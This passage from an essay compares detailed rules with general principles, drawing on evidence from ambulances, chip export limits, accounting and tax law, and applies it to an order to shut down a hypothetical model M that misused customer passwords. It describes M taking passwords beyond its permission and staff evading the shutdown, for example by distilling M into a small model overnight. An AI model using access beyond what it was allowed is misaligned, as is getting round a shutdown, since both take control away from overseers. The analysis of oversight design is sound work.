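People may learn the content of a command in order to get around it, but the basic comparison assumes they learn it only to decide whether to follow it. The account manager could have every customer sign standard instructions that name all of the customer's accounts, and every request M made would then pass. Suppose this lets through one improper request in a hundred, and each takes 20 hours to clean up. That adds an average of 12 minutes per request, bringing the rule to 13 minutes, compared with 10 for the principle, so the rule never saves time overall. This calculation favors the principle by assuming that nobody games it, but it shows how little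 gaming it takes to cancel the rule's savings.

In the 1997 article, Kaplow does point out that taxpayers devise complicated schemes to get around simple laws, and suggests that a more complex law could cost less overall if it discouraged those schemes. The same could happen with M's passwords if one more sentence required customers to name accounts separately for each job. Whether that sentence is worth writing depends on how people respond to it, which is an empirical question.

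### Specific and general rules in practice

*The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions* (Mulder, Jordan and Rink, 2015) reports five studies comparing specific rules with general ones. People made ethical decisions more often under specific rules, apparently because those rules left less room for rationalizing. The studies ruled out the explanations that people feared punishment more under a specific rule or failed to see how a general one applied. The result fits work on elastic justification, in which vague information gave people more scope to reach the answer they wanted.

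However, a specific rule had no effect on decisions it didn't mention, while the effect of a general rule depended less on the kind of behavior people faced. Mulder and colleagues also found no benefit from giving people both. They suggest that people may interpret the general rule in light of the specific one. If so, when a head of safety lists five machines and then adds "and generally keep M from doing harm", staff may take the last part to mean harm on those five machines. The studies measured individual ethical decisions, so they don't show what a team would do with a week to study the wording.

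Accountants and their clients do study the wording. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 occasions on which they believed a client was trying to manage its earnings, that is, to steer its reported profits toward the figure it wanted.

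Managers were more likely to structure a transaction to fit an accounting standard when the standard was precise. For example, American companies once had to put a lease on their balance sheets if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value, so a company could arrange a lease at 89% to stay below the threshold. Auditors were also less likely to demand a correction when a client had structured its transaction around a precise standard, because it is hard to object to 89% when the threshold is 90%.

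But managers also attempted earnings management under imprecise standards. They did it by making a convenient judgment, without restructuring anything, and auditors were less likely to correct those attempts. Precision seems to have influenced how managers attempted it more than whether they tried.

The survey has serious limits. The auditors, all from one firm, described cases from memory and had to infer what their clients intended. They could report only the attempts they had noticed, and well-structured transactions may be the easiest to overlook. The 515 attempts they recalled also cannot show how often managers were tempted but made no attempt.

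### Response times in English ambulances and hospitals

England's health service offers better evidence on what happens when managers' jobs depend on meeting a precise target. From 2001 the government gave trusts, the local organizations that run the service, annual ratings of zero to three stars. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening ("category A") within eight minutes. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Managers who missed key targets risked public shaming and dismissal.

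Reported performance improved greatly. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, but by the spring of 2004 5.3% did. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that three ambulance trusts met the eight-minute target in the year to March 2001, and 26 out of 31 did four years later. Wales adopted the same target without the star ratings, and with no consequences attached, the target apparently had little effect. Wales missed it, lowered it to 65% and then to 60%, and missed those targets as well.

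People also gamed the targets once consequences were attached. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found evidence that someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. On a graph, accurate times would have tailed off gradually, but these spiked at eight minutes and then dropped suddenly. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Other hospitals had to give patients a bed within 12 hours of emergency admission, and met this rule by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

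Falsifying a time breaks the rule and hides the breach. The trolleys and the waiting ambulances are much better examples of creative compliance, since the hospital could argue that the patient had a bed or hadn't arrived yet. Staff allegedly moved some ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes. That might have saved lives overall while leaving people in villages worse off, and Bevan and Hamblin doubt that the policy's makers would have accepted it.

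The definition of an emergency was another weak point. Each trust decided for itself which calls counted as category A, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues had classified calls by whether an ambulance could arrive in time. Inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, so much of the variation may have come from honest disagreement about what "life-threatening" means.

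The worst harm occurred in care that wasn't measured. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A parliamentary committee reported that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood can't say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey remembered being seen that quickly. Some of that difference may come from poor memory. The studies they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of the organizations examined, but most of the samples weren't random.

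The government kept the eight-minute ambulance target for years. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that eventually one in four dispatched vehicles was stood down before arriving. A national review then wrote new targets based on what patients needed, instead of pressing trusts to do better on the old ones.

Like these trusts, AI companies produce most of the data that regulators use to judge them. An evaluator deciding whether a model crossed a threshold is in much the same position as an ambulance controller looking at a response time of eight minutes and ten seconds. But a spike was easy to see in thousands of ambulance calls a day, and a company may test only a handful of new models in a year.

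### Chips designed to fit under the line

The clearest AI example of a bright line is the US limit on chip exports to China. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips, mainly to stop China's military from benefiting from them. The rule covered a chip if it both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

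Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training AI models, scored 4,992 for processing power and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing power but a connection speed of 400. It followed this with the H800, a similarly modified version of its stronger H100. The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could reduce whichever feature its customers would miss least. Customers seem to have managed with the slower connections. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

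The department revised the rule in October 2023, a year after the original. It dropped the test of connection speed, so chips with slowed connections, such as the A800 and H800, became restricted. It also set lower limits for chips that packed a lot of processing into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to replace a large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 for chips of its density. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 at training models, but it could read from its memory faster. The rule didn't limit memory speed, which matters a great deal for running finished models.

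Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned a chip to avoid a cut-off, she would control the new one the next day. But the government didn't require a license for the H20 until April 2025, and it reversed course that summer. In January 2026 it began considering licenses case by case for far more powerful chips, as long as they fell below new limits on processing and memory bandwidth. Trade negotiations and money influenced those later decisions, so they are weak evidence of whether the earlier limits had worked.

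Whether Nvidia complied creatively depends on what the limits were for. Nvidia can argue that by publishing a limit, the government promised to accept anything below it, and that it could have set a lower limit if it wanted to ban the A800. Many exporters would have to stop trading if they couldn't rely on published limits. But the department had explained why it wanted to restrict these chips, and a slightly slower connection did little to address those reasons. Nvidia's argument is harder to make for the H20 than for the A800, because Raimondo had by then openly warned against this kind of redesign.

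The account manager can exploit a gap in an afternoon, while Nvidia needed engineers, factories and a large market to make exploiting one worthwhile. But the government could see exactly what Nvidia had done, because Nvidia had to publish the chips' specifications to sell them. Quietly moving a job to another cluster creates no such public record.

### Training compute as a definition of a frontier model

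Lawmakers use a similar number, the computing operations spent on training, to decide which AI models to regulate. SB 53, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, explains the appeal. Developers can measure training compute, regulators can verify it, and both can estimate it before training begins, so a company knows early whether a law will apply. The article also warns that compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for how dangerous it is. As developers learn to train capable models with less compute, a fixed threshold will miss more of them.

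Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, expected companies to look for creative ways to count their compute. They compared compute thresholds with the American requirement that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large sums into smaller ones. SB 53 blocks the most obvious way of splitting a training run, because it also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning.

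Distillation is harder to classify. Suppose a company trains a very large model for internal use, then trains a smaller one from scratch to imitate its answers. The company could argue that the small model is a new model whose modest training compute should be counted separately, although much of its ability came from training the large one. The large model would still be a frontier model, and the company would still have to send the state summaries of the risks from using it internally. But it might not have to publish a transparency report when it released the small one. No company is known to have done this to avoid the law, and many distill models because small ones are cheaper to run.

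Lawmakers have tried to back up the number with other tests, and it matters a lot whether they join the tests with "or" or "and". The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it exceeded 10^26 operations or could be expected to perform as well as a model that did so in 2024, so a company couldn't avoid coverage by training more efficiently. The final version replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost test and required a model to meet both remaining tests. As computing gets cheaper, more models would have fallen below the cost threshold and avoided coverage. The 2022 chip rule had the same weakness, since it didn't cover a chip that failed either test.

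The EU AI Act comes closer to the May version. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer just under the threshold therefore can't be sure of avoiding designation. The drawback is that the developer also can't be sure what it has to do, which makes a training run harder to plan.

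### What detailed rules do well

Besides giving staff fair notice, a detailed rule lets an engineer act without asking anyone. If M starts emptying a customer's accounts at three in the morning, and the rule is to cut its network connection whenever it makes an unauthorized payment, the engineer can do that within minutes. If her instruction were to "respond proportionately", she would have to wake someone up to discuss what is proportionate while M kept taking money.

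A clear rule also makes a breach easy to prove. If the order is to stop M on a named server by 18:00 and the log shows M running there at 18:07, the head of safety doesn't need to find out what the engineer was thinking. A clear rule can also leave someone who planned to exploit a loophole with no way to get what he wants except by breaking the rule. Once the order names the research cluster, the account manager has to obey, disobey openly or falsify a record, and the last two are much riskier for him than his original plan.

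Precise limits can even expose the people who game them. The spike at eight minutes showed inspectors which ambulance trusts to investigate, and a chip's score of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the government had told ambulances to arrive "promptly", trusts could have let standards slip without producing any suspicious pattern.

These advantages are greatest when the drafter knows what could go wrong and the situation won't change much before people use the rule. Detailed rules are therefore well suited to cutting off a running model. They are less suited to limiting what a model may be able to do before release, because the drafters are predicting the abilities of systems that don't exist yet.

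### The order about M, rewritten

With all this in mind, the head of safety could replace the original ten words with something like this:

> By 18:00 Frankfurt time on Friday, the duty engineer will stop every running copy of model M, and of any model fine-tuned from M, on every machine that we own or rent or that another company uses to run M for our customers. That includes the production servers, the research cluster, the programmers' copy, M Support and the cloud company's copy. Jobs in progress stop too, and we will pay any contractual penalties. Nobody may delete M's weights or logs, or give anyone else a copy. The hospital pharmacy may keep M running until 08:00 on Saturday, but only to check prescriptions. By 19:00 on Friday the duty engineer will send me a list of the machines and the time each one stopped. Nobody may restart any copy without my written permission.

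This takes perhaps an afternoon to write, including the phone calls to find out where M is running, and the company can reuse most of it for the next model. It would have stopped the account manager's plan and every other evasion of the original order described so far. The engineer no longer has to decide whether a pilot counts as production, and she can't leave the cloud company's copy to the sales department.

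But the researcher still has 12 days of M's output. On Friday evening she could take a small model that the company downloaded from another developer and train it overnight to imitate M. The new model would contain none of M's weights, so it wouldn't be a fine-tuned version of M and the order wouldn't cover it. The account manager's customer could have its job running again by Saturday morning, with access to the same files and passwords. If M took passwords without permission on any of the jobs in that output, the small model may have learned to do the same.

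The head of safety could extend the order to any model trained on M's output. But M has long written text for customers, and plenty of it is now on the web, so almost any recent model has probably trained on some. Read literally, the new order would shut down half the systems in the company, including ones nobody has reason to fear. The head of safety could limit it to models trained "mainly" on M's output, but then someone would have to decide what "mainly" means.

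## Principles

Instead of defining "mainly", the head of safety could give up listing systems and write down what the shutdown is supposed to achieve:

> From 18:00 on Friday until we understand why M misuses passwords, nobody may let M, or any system likely to have the same fault, expose customers or the company to unnecessary risk.

This order covers the small model that the researcher could train overnight to imitate M, since a model trained on M's output may well have picked up its fault. It exempts the many systems that have been exposed to only a few pages of M's writing on the web. As Kaplow would predict, the order is quick to write and slow to apply. People who favor principles would add that it is harder for staff to game.

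### The argument for stating the goal

Their argument has three premises:

1. A creative complier needs an edge to step over, such as the end of a list or a limit of ten minutes. A goal has no edge, because anything that defeats the goal breaches the order.
2. Drafters can't foresee every case, but people who know the goal can use their judgment in cases that nobody foresaw.
3. People who don't know exactly where the limit is will stay well away from it.

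The first premise is nearly true by definition. When an order states its purpose, conduct that defeats the purpose also violates the order's wording, so the account manager can no longer claim that he obeyed. In practice, he still has plenty of room to argue about whether he defeated the purpose.

### How staff could satisfy the principle and keep M running

The account manager starts with the word "unnecessary". His customer will lose money if it doesn't get its results on Monday, so he concludes that some risk is necessary. He limits M to the accounts the customer has named, asks someone there to check on it twice a day, and writes a half-page assessment that rates the risk as low. M then works on a production server all weekend, which the detailed order would have ruled out.

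The researcher wants to use her small model, but on Friday afternoon she has time to test it on only ten jobs. It misuses no passwords, and she concludes that it is unlikely to share M's fault. But a faulty model that misuses a password on one job in 200 would pass a ten-job test about 95% of the time. She would have to run about 600 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The order doesn't specify how much testing justifies "unlikely".

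Both of them made convenient estimates of how likely and how serious the harm was. They didn't need a gap in the wording, because a principle leaves those estimates to whoever applies it. The auditors Nelson and colleagues surveyed saw much the same thing under imprecise accounting standards and were less likely to correct it.

The head of safety would also struggle to correct it on Monday, because a breach of the principle can't be proved from a log. They would have to show that "low" was an unreasonable assessment, and a colleague who also thinks the incidents were minor might disagree.

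The account manager is complying creatively if he knows that the head of safety would reject his assessment. If he believes the assessment, he has made a mistake. The experiments by Mulder and colleagues suggest that people talk themselves into such mistakes more easily under general rules than under specific ones.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

The second premise is more convincing. The principle covers the small model, which a page of definitions missed, and it lets the engineer leave the hospital pharmacy's copy on overnight without waiting for a written exception. But the person using their judgment is often the one who wants M to stay on, and they may know only some of the facts.

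Hart's point about unforeseen cases applies to principles too. Suppose that at 18:00 on Friday M is halfway through restoring a customer's files after a cyberattack. If it stops, the customer stays offline all weekend, but if it continues, it keeps the administrator passwords it needs for the work. The head of safety has never considered how to weigh one danger against the other, so the engineer can't find the answer in the words "unnecessary risk". She has to choose for herself, and another engineer might reasonably choose differently. Leaving the choice to her may still be better than a rule that gives the wrong answer.

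### Whether uncertainty makes people careful

Some of the best evidence for the third premise comes from corporate accounting. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to report a lease. Those working under a less precise standard were less likely to report it in the way that flattered the company's accounts. They also agreed with one another more, which is surprising because critics of principles-based standards usually predict more disagreement.

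Agoglia and colleagues also looked at the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. Under the more precise standard, financial officers were less likely to report aggressively if the committee was strong. Under the less precise standard, they found that the committee's strength had no effect.

Companies with weak safety committees may not be the ones that benefit most from principles, even if an imprecise standard partly makes up for weak oversight in financial reporting. Financial officers know that outside auditors, regulators and shareholders' lawyers may examine their company's accounts, however weak its own committee is. An engineer who decides that a risk is necessary may have no reason to expect that anyone will ever ask her about it.

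Vagueness can have the opposite effect when nobody is going to check. In the traffic-light game run by Molleman and colleagues, nobody punished violations, and an ambiguous signal made people less likely to wait. John Calfee and Richard Craswell explained in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) why uncertainty can make people more or less careful to comply. Someone who can't tell where the limit is may do more than the law requires, to be safe, or may do less and hope to get away with it.

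The principle deters the account manager only if a check is likely enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping the job running is worth $5,000 to him, that getting caught would cost him $20,000, and that a checker would reject his risk assessment 60% of the time. If a check is certain, his expected loss is $12,000, so he turns M off. If the chance of a check is one in ten, his expected loss is $1,200, so he leaves M on. The chance must be above about 42% to deter him.

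Under the detailed order, the logs would always prove the breach, so any chance of a check above 25% would deter him. But the order doesn't cover the small model, so if he moves the job there, he has nothing to fear from a check. So for the same amount of checking, the rule better deters conduct it covers, while the principle better deters conduct the rule misses.

### When principles give more certainty than rules

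Lawyers often defend detailed rules because they make the law certain. Freedman notes in *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility* that people often think certainty requires specific rules instead of a general principle. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that whether detailed rules make the law certain depends on what the law regulates.

He thought rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and no huge economic interests are at stake, as with a rule about which side of the road to drive on. When the conduct is complex and changing, and a lot of money depends on it, he thought principles tend to give more certainty.

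This happens in tax law, where legislators keep adding rules to close gaps. Each new rule may be clear by itself, but it interacts with hundreds of others, and a rich taxpayer can pay advisers to find a combination that produces a result nobody intended. Nobody knows whether the scheme works until a court rules on it. In 1992 an Australian judge, William Deane, called the country's income tax act a "legislative jungle" where even lawyers and accountants were likely to get lost unless they specialized in tax. The Australian Treasury's *The coherent principles approach to tax law design* quotes the remark.

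Braithwaite thought that binding principles backed by non-binding rules would give even more certainty. The head of safety could issue the principle about M as the order and attach the list of machines as guidance. An engineer who stopped every machine on the list would normally have done enough. But if she had first copied M to an unlisted machine, following the list wouldn't excuse her. Braithwaite expected this design to work best when regulators and the people they regulate regularly discuss cases and develop a shared sense of what the principle requires.

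The EU's AI Act has a similar structure for the most capable general-purpose models. It requires their developers to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, describes how. But the act also lets developers rely on the code to show that they comply. If regulators accept that without looking further, developers can treat the code as a set of binding rules and look for its gaps.

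Defenders of rules will object that Braithwaite's design weakens fair notice. An engineer who follows the list in good faith could still be accused of breaching the principle. The head of safety could reduce this risk by promising not to punish anyone who followed the guidance without trying to get around the order, but then someone has to judge the engineer's intent.

Braithwaite's conditions favor a rule for stopping a running model but a principle for deciding whether its successor is safe to release, because the release decision is complex and the company may have a lot of money at stake.

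### Nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States

In *The Politics of Legalism*, John and Valerie Braithwaite (1995) examined whether inspectors apply precise rules more consistently than vague ones. Australia had introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes in 1987, covering matters such as residents' dignity and a "homelike environment". The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most inspectors also checked state standards, for a total of over a thousand. The Braithwaites had expected the Australian standards to be hopelessly unreliable and were rather embarrassed by them.

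To test them, a senior nurse visited each of 50 Australian homes at the same time as the official inspection team. The nurse and the team didn't discuss the standards during the visit. Each then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The Braithwaites compared the results with earlier American studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes.

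| Inspections compared | Homes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: official team and independent nurse, same visit | 50 | Reliability of 0.93 for total scores, where 1 is perfect; same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes |
| Wisconsin: state and federal teams, about a month apart | 20 | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| Tennessee: two state teams, a day apart | 21 | Second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first team cited |
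| New York and Massachusetts: two teams, same visit | 13 | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |

Two Australian raters who both passed a home counted as agreeing, whereas the American percentages cover only failings. This probably explains little of the difference in agreement, because the Australian raters were no more likely to agree on passes than on failings. Timing may explain more, since the best American result came from two teams who were in the building together.

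The Braithwaites also observed 103 inspections in the two countries and concluded that American inspectors had far too many standards to keep in mind. The inspectors formed a general impression of what was wrong, then searched the list for a standard to cite. Depending on how hard they searched, they might cite the same problem under one standard, under several or not at all. The team leader then ticked "met" for the remaining standards without reading them. The large number of rules had given inspectors more discretion, because they could choose which ones to use.

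Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one. They listed the evidence for and against each rating, went back for more if they didn't have enough, and had to give the home's managers their reasons.

Detailed procedures also helped American homes game inspections. If inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents. Administrators showed the researchers how they kept records to match the inspectors' procedures. The Braithwaites summed up the administrators' attitude as "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." This evidence comes from interviews and observation. The reliability figures measure how often inspectors agreed and don't show how often homes fooled them.

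The Braithwaites raised several objections to their own conclusion. The samples were small, and every study had design flaws. Part of the disagreement might also be a statistical artifact, because an inspector with 500 standards has more ways to cite the wrong one. They replied that this explanation doesn't help a home that gets the wrong rating, and that the added room for error is itself a reason to have fewer standards.

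More seriously, the Australian inspectors may have agreed because they didn't look closely. American inspectors watched staff give out medicine and often found errors in 10% or more of cases, a problem that Australian visits consistently missed. Two AI evaluators could likewise agree that a model's risks are acceptable because both read only the summary.

Australia also had advantages that AI regulators lack. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards, and 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on them. When inspectors weren't sure whether a home respected its residents' privacy, they could ask the residents. M's customers might be able to report a misused password, but evaluators can't interview the victims of a cyberattack that a new model might one day make possible.

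Even broad standards can become a routine. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes "ritualism", in which people follow a regulator's procedures but lose sight of the goals. Oakden, a state-run home in South Australia, passed an accreditation audit in 2016 under the broad standards that had replaced the original 31. In 2017, the state's chief psychiatrist reported that its staff had abused and neglected residents.

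### Black's seven paradoxes

In 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator, announced that it would rely more on principles, such as a duty to treat customers fairly. Julia Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, used the FSA to explain why supporters and critics of this approach could both be right. She described seven paradoxes:

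- **Interpretation:** principles make a regulator's aims clearer to some readers but harder for others to interpret, especially lawyers.
- **Communication:** stating a rule's purpose can help regulators and firms understand each other, but it can also get in the way.
- **Compliance:** firms may choose their own methods, but they often play safe because they don't know what the regulator will accept.
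- **Enforcement:** regulators gain flexibility, but may use it timidly, especially if politicians don't support tough action.
- **Internal management:** a firm's compliance staff get more scope to use their judgment, but the extra work can overwhelm them.
- **Ethics:** principles can encourage an ethical culture, but they also make firms ration their compliance efforts according to risk, which can stifle it.
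- **Trust:** principles can help regulators and firms trust each other, but they work only if some trust already exists.

The compliance paradox helps explain why principles become detailed guidance. A firm that doesn't know what the regulator will accept asks for examples. The regulator provides some, other firms copy them, and soon everyone treats the examples as rules. Schauer argued in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005) that people who have to apply a standard often turn it into something more like a rule. After the FSA had cut some of its detailed rules, its handbook still ran to several thousand pages.

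The same could happen with M. An investigator asks whether a short test run counts as "unnecessary risk", and the head of safety replies that anything under ten minutes is fine. The investigator tells the rest of the team. A month later, everyone knows about the ten-minute limit and hardly anyone remembers the principle. The order then has a precise limit after all, one that nobody chose with much care.

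Black recommended that regulators keep detailed rules and combine them with principles in tiers. Rules would support the principles in some areas, and principles would stop people from exploiting gaps in the rules. Christopher Decker's *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches* (2018), a research paper for the UK Government, found that few regulators use either approach in a pure form. It also found little systematic research comparing the two.

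Black called trust the "ultimate paradox". A firm that doesn't trust its regulator worries that officials will decide after the fact what a principle meant, so it asks for precise rules or uses lawyers to protect itself. The regulator, in turn, can't leave difficult judgments to a firm it doesn't trust. Principles are therefore most likely to fail when the two sides distrust each other.

The financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of the FSA's approach. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, suffered a bank run in September 2007, and a parliamentary committee severely criticized the FSA's supervision. In 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach doesn't work with people who have no principles. *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) examines what regulators could learn from the crisis. Northern Rock's failure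 doesn't show that more detailed rules would have worked better, because the FSA still had thousands of pages of them, and Black had already pointed out that regulators who rely on rules face many of the same paradoxes.

Some evidence suggests that trust improves compliance. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) examined inspections of 410 Australian nursing homes and found an association between perceived trust and better compliance. But inspectors intervened more in homes they had good reason to distrust. Some homes may have earned inspectors' trust by complying, so an AI regulator shouldn't assume that trusting a company will make it behave better.

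### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments first require frontier AI developers to follow high-level safety principles, then add more detailed rules over time. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers follow the principles, and governments would urgently build up their regulators' expertise and staff. Some requirements could be detailed rules from the start.

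The proposal rests on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks from frontier AI poorly, and those risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
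- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that people who reject these assumptions might prefer more rules. But two of the assumptions, if true, create a problem for the proposal. Developers with poor incentives have a reason to game a principle, and regulators who know little may not notice.

There is good reason to think that developers' incentives are still poor in 2026. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic, and OpenAI read its safeguards rule narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's cautious cybersecurity rating for the same model shows that companies don't always choose the convenient answer. But a principle such as "keep risks acceptable" would leave many close calls to people working under this pressure.

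Regulators seem weaker than the proposal requires. California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable before anyone had published the evidence of faked logs, and the private groups that found that evidence depended on OpenAI for access. A regulator may well be better at judging a company's practices than at writing rules, but it can't judge them without seeing the records.

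California has gone only part of the way toward the proposal. SB 53 lets large developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, as a principle would, but it doesn't hold them to a principle. The state doesn't yet have the oversight powers that officials recommended in November. It is also suing OpenAI, so there is probably little of the trust that Black thought principles depend on.

The proposal could still work if governments build the oversight first, or at least at the same time. Early detailed rules could sensibly cover record-keeping and access, such as requiring developers to preserve complete test logs and let a regulator copy them. Companies would have little room to dispute what that rule means, and the logs would make it more likely that someone catches a self-serving judgment about safety.

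The head of safety could add a similar rule to the principle about M: "Anyone who wants to keep a copy running must send me their reasons by noon on Friday and wait for my written answer." The account manager could still write his half page, but he would have to send it while there is still time to turn M off, and to someone who has read the incident reports and doesn't consider them minor.

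## Anti-avoidance clauses

The head of safety could keep the page of definitions without giving up the principle by adding an anti-avoidance clause, which applies the order to arrangements made to escape it. If the researcher trained a small model to imitate M so that the customer's job could continue, the company would treat her as having left M running. Tax lawyers have the most experience writing such clauses.

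### The parts of the UK's general anti-abuse rule

In December 2010 the British government asked a barrister, Graham Aaronson, to study whether the country needed a general rule against tax avoidance. His group recommended a rule aimed only at abusive schemes, according to guidance from HMRC (2020), the UK tax authority. Parliament enacted the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) in the *Finance Act 2013*.

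Ross Martin's *GAAR creation and sale of pension obligation not reasonable* describes a scheme in which a company promised R, who was 45, a pension of £14,526 a year from the age of 70. A few months later, the company paid someone else, S, £185,000 to take over the duty to pay that pension. The company claimed a tax deduction for the expense, and nobody paid income tax or national insurance through the payroll.

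To use the GAAR, HMRC must first identify an arrangement. The act's definition includes any agreement, understanding or series of transactions, even if it is not legally enforceable, so officials can consider the promise and its sale together. The arrangement must also produce a tax advantage, such as a smaller or later bill.

There is also a purpose test, which requires that it be reasonable to conclude, from all the circumstances, that getting the advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of the arrangement. The circumstances can be enough to show this, so HMRC doesn't need a confession or an incriminating email.

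These tests would also cover much ordinary behavior, since people who put their savings in a tax-free account usually do it to pay less tax. The GAAR therefore applies only to abusive arrangements, meaning those that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a scheme is unreasonable must still rule for the taxpayer if another sensible person could disagree.

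The judge considers, among other things, whether the scheme's results fit the policy behind the tax rules, whether any of its steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether it was meant to exploit a shortcoming in the rules. If HMRC had already accepted the practice, that helps the taxpayer. If the scheme is abusive, HMRC makes "just and reasonable" adjustments to cancel the tax advantage. Since 2016 HMRC has also been able to charge a penalty of 60% of the advantage.

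HMRC must prove that an arrangement is abusive, and it normally has to ask the GAAR Advisory Panel for an opinion before it can act. Three panel members consider each case. They decide whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action, which is a simpler question than the one the judge answers, as Drysdale explains in *Dirty dozen*. In the pension case they decided it wasn't, partly because the steps were abnormal. Courts must take the panel's opinions into account but can reach a different conclusion. The panel is less independent than a court because HMRC's commissioners appoint its chair and members, according to HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*.

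In its guidance, HMRC (2021) tells taxpayers to cancel the advantage from an abusive arrangement in their own tax returns, even if they have received no notice and the panel has given no opinion.

### Canada's 2024 changes

Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988, and many people there think it has been too weak. Geoffrey Loomer, a tax law scholar, told members of parliament that academic writing generally concludes that the rule hasn't worked as intended (transcript on openparliament.ca).

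The government strengthened the rule in a law that took effect in June 2024. Before then, the rule covered a transaction only if its primary purpose was to obtain a tax benefit. Now that need only be one of the main purposes, as Mondaq's *A Canadian Tax Lawyer's Case Commentary on Magren Holdings Ltd v Canada* explains, so a genuine business reason no longer keeps a transaction outside the rule. In M's case, the account manager could say that he moved the job mainly to please his customer, and that escaping the shutdown was only a means to that end. That argument might work under Canada's old test, but it would be much harder to make under the new one.

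Canada also added an economic substance test, described in Parr Business Law's *Bill-C59 New GAAR Rules*. Roughly, if a transaction changes little except the tax owed, that counts against it. The third change was a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit. Loomer thought it was too early to know whether any of these changes would affect how judges decide cases.

### General and targeted clauses

The British and Canadian rules are general because they can apply to almost any way of avoiding the taxes they cover. A targeted clause deals with one known trick. In 1986, for example, Congress made it a crime to split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 threshold for bank reports.

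A targeted clause gives people clearer warning, and investigators know what to look for. But it only covers tricks that somebody has already thought of. If the head of safety had written "nobody may move M's work to another cluster" after the account manager's first attempt, the clause would not have covered the small model.

Targeted clauses can also fail for reasons unrelated to their wording. In 2026 a British tribunal agreed with HMRC that a clause about transactions in securities applied to four people, but the taxpayers won because HMRC had sent its assessments too late, according to Ross Martin's *HMRC lose anti-avoidance case due to assessments being out of time*.

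### Weisbach's argument for simpler rules

In "Formalism in the Tax Law" (1999), the American tax scholar David Weisbach gave probably the best argument for a general clause. He built on Kaplow's point that a detailed rule isn't worth writing if hardly anyone will use it, which suggests that drafters should leave out rare cases.

Writing rules only for common cases doesn't work when people are looking for loopholes. If a tax law produces the wrong result for some odd transaction that hardly anyone makes, advisers will notice, and soon many people will be making it. Drafters therefore have to write rules for the odd transactions too, and the law keeps getting longer.

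A general clause breaks this cycle because people no longer gain anything by seeking out odd transactions. Drafters can then leave those transactions out of the main rules and keep the rules short. For example, hardly anyone trains a model overnight to imitate one that is about to be shut down. With a general clause, the head of safety doesn't need to write a paragraph about that, or about licensing M's weights to a customer on a Thursday.

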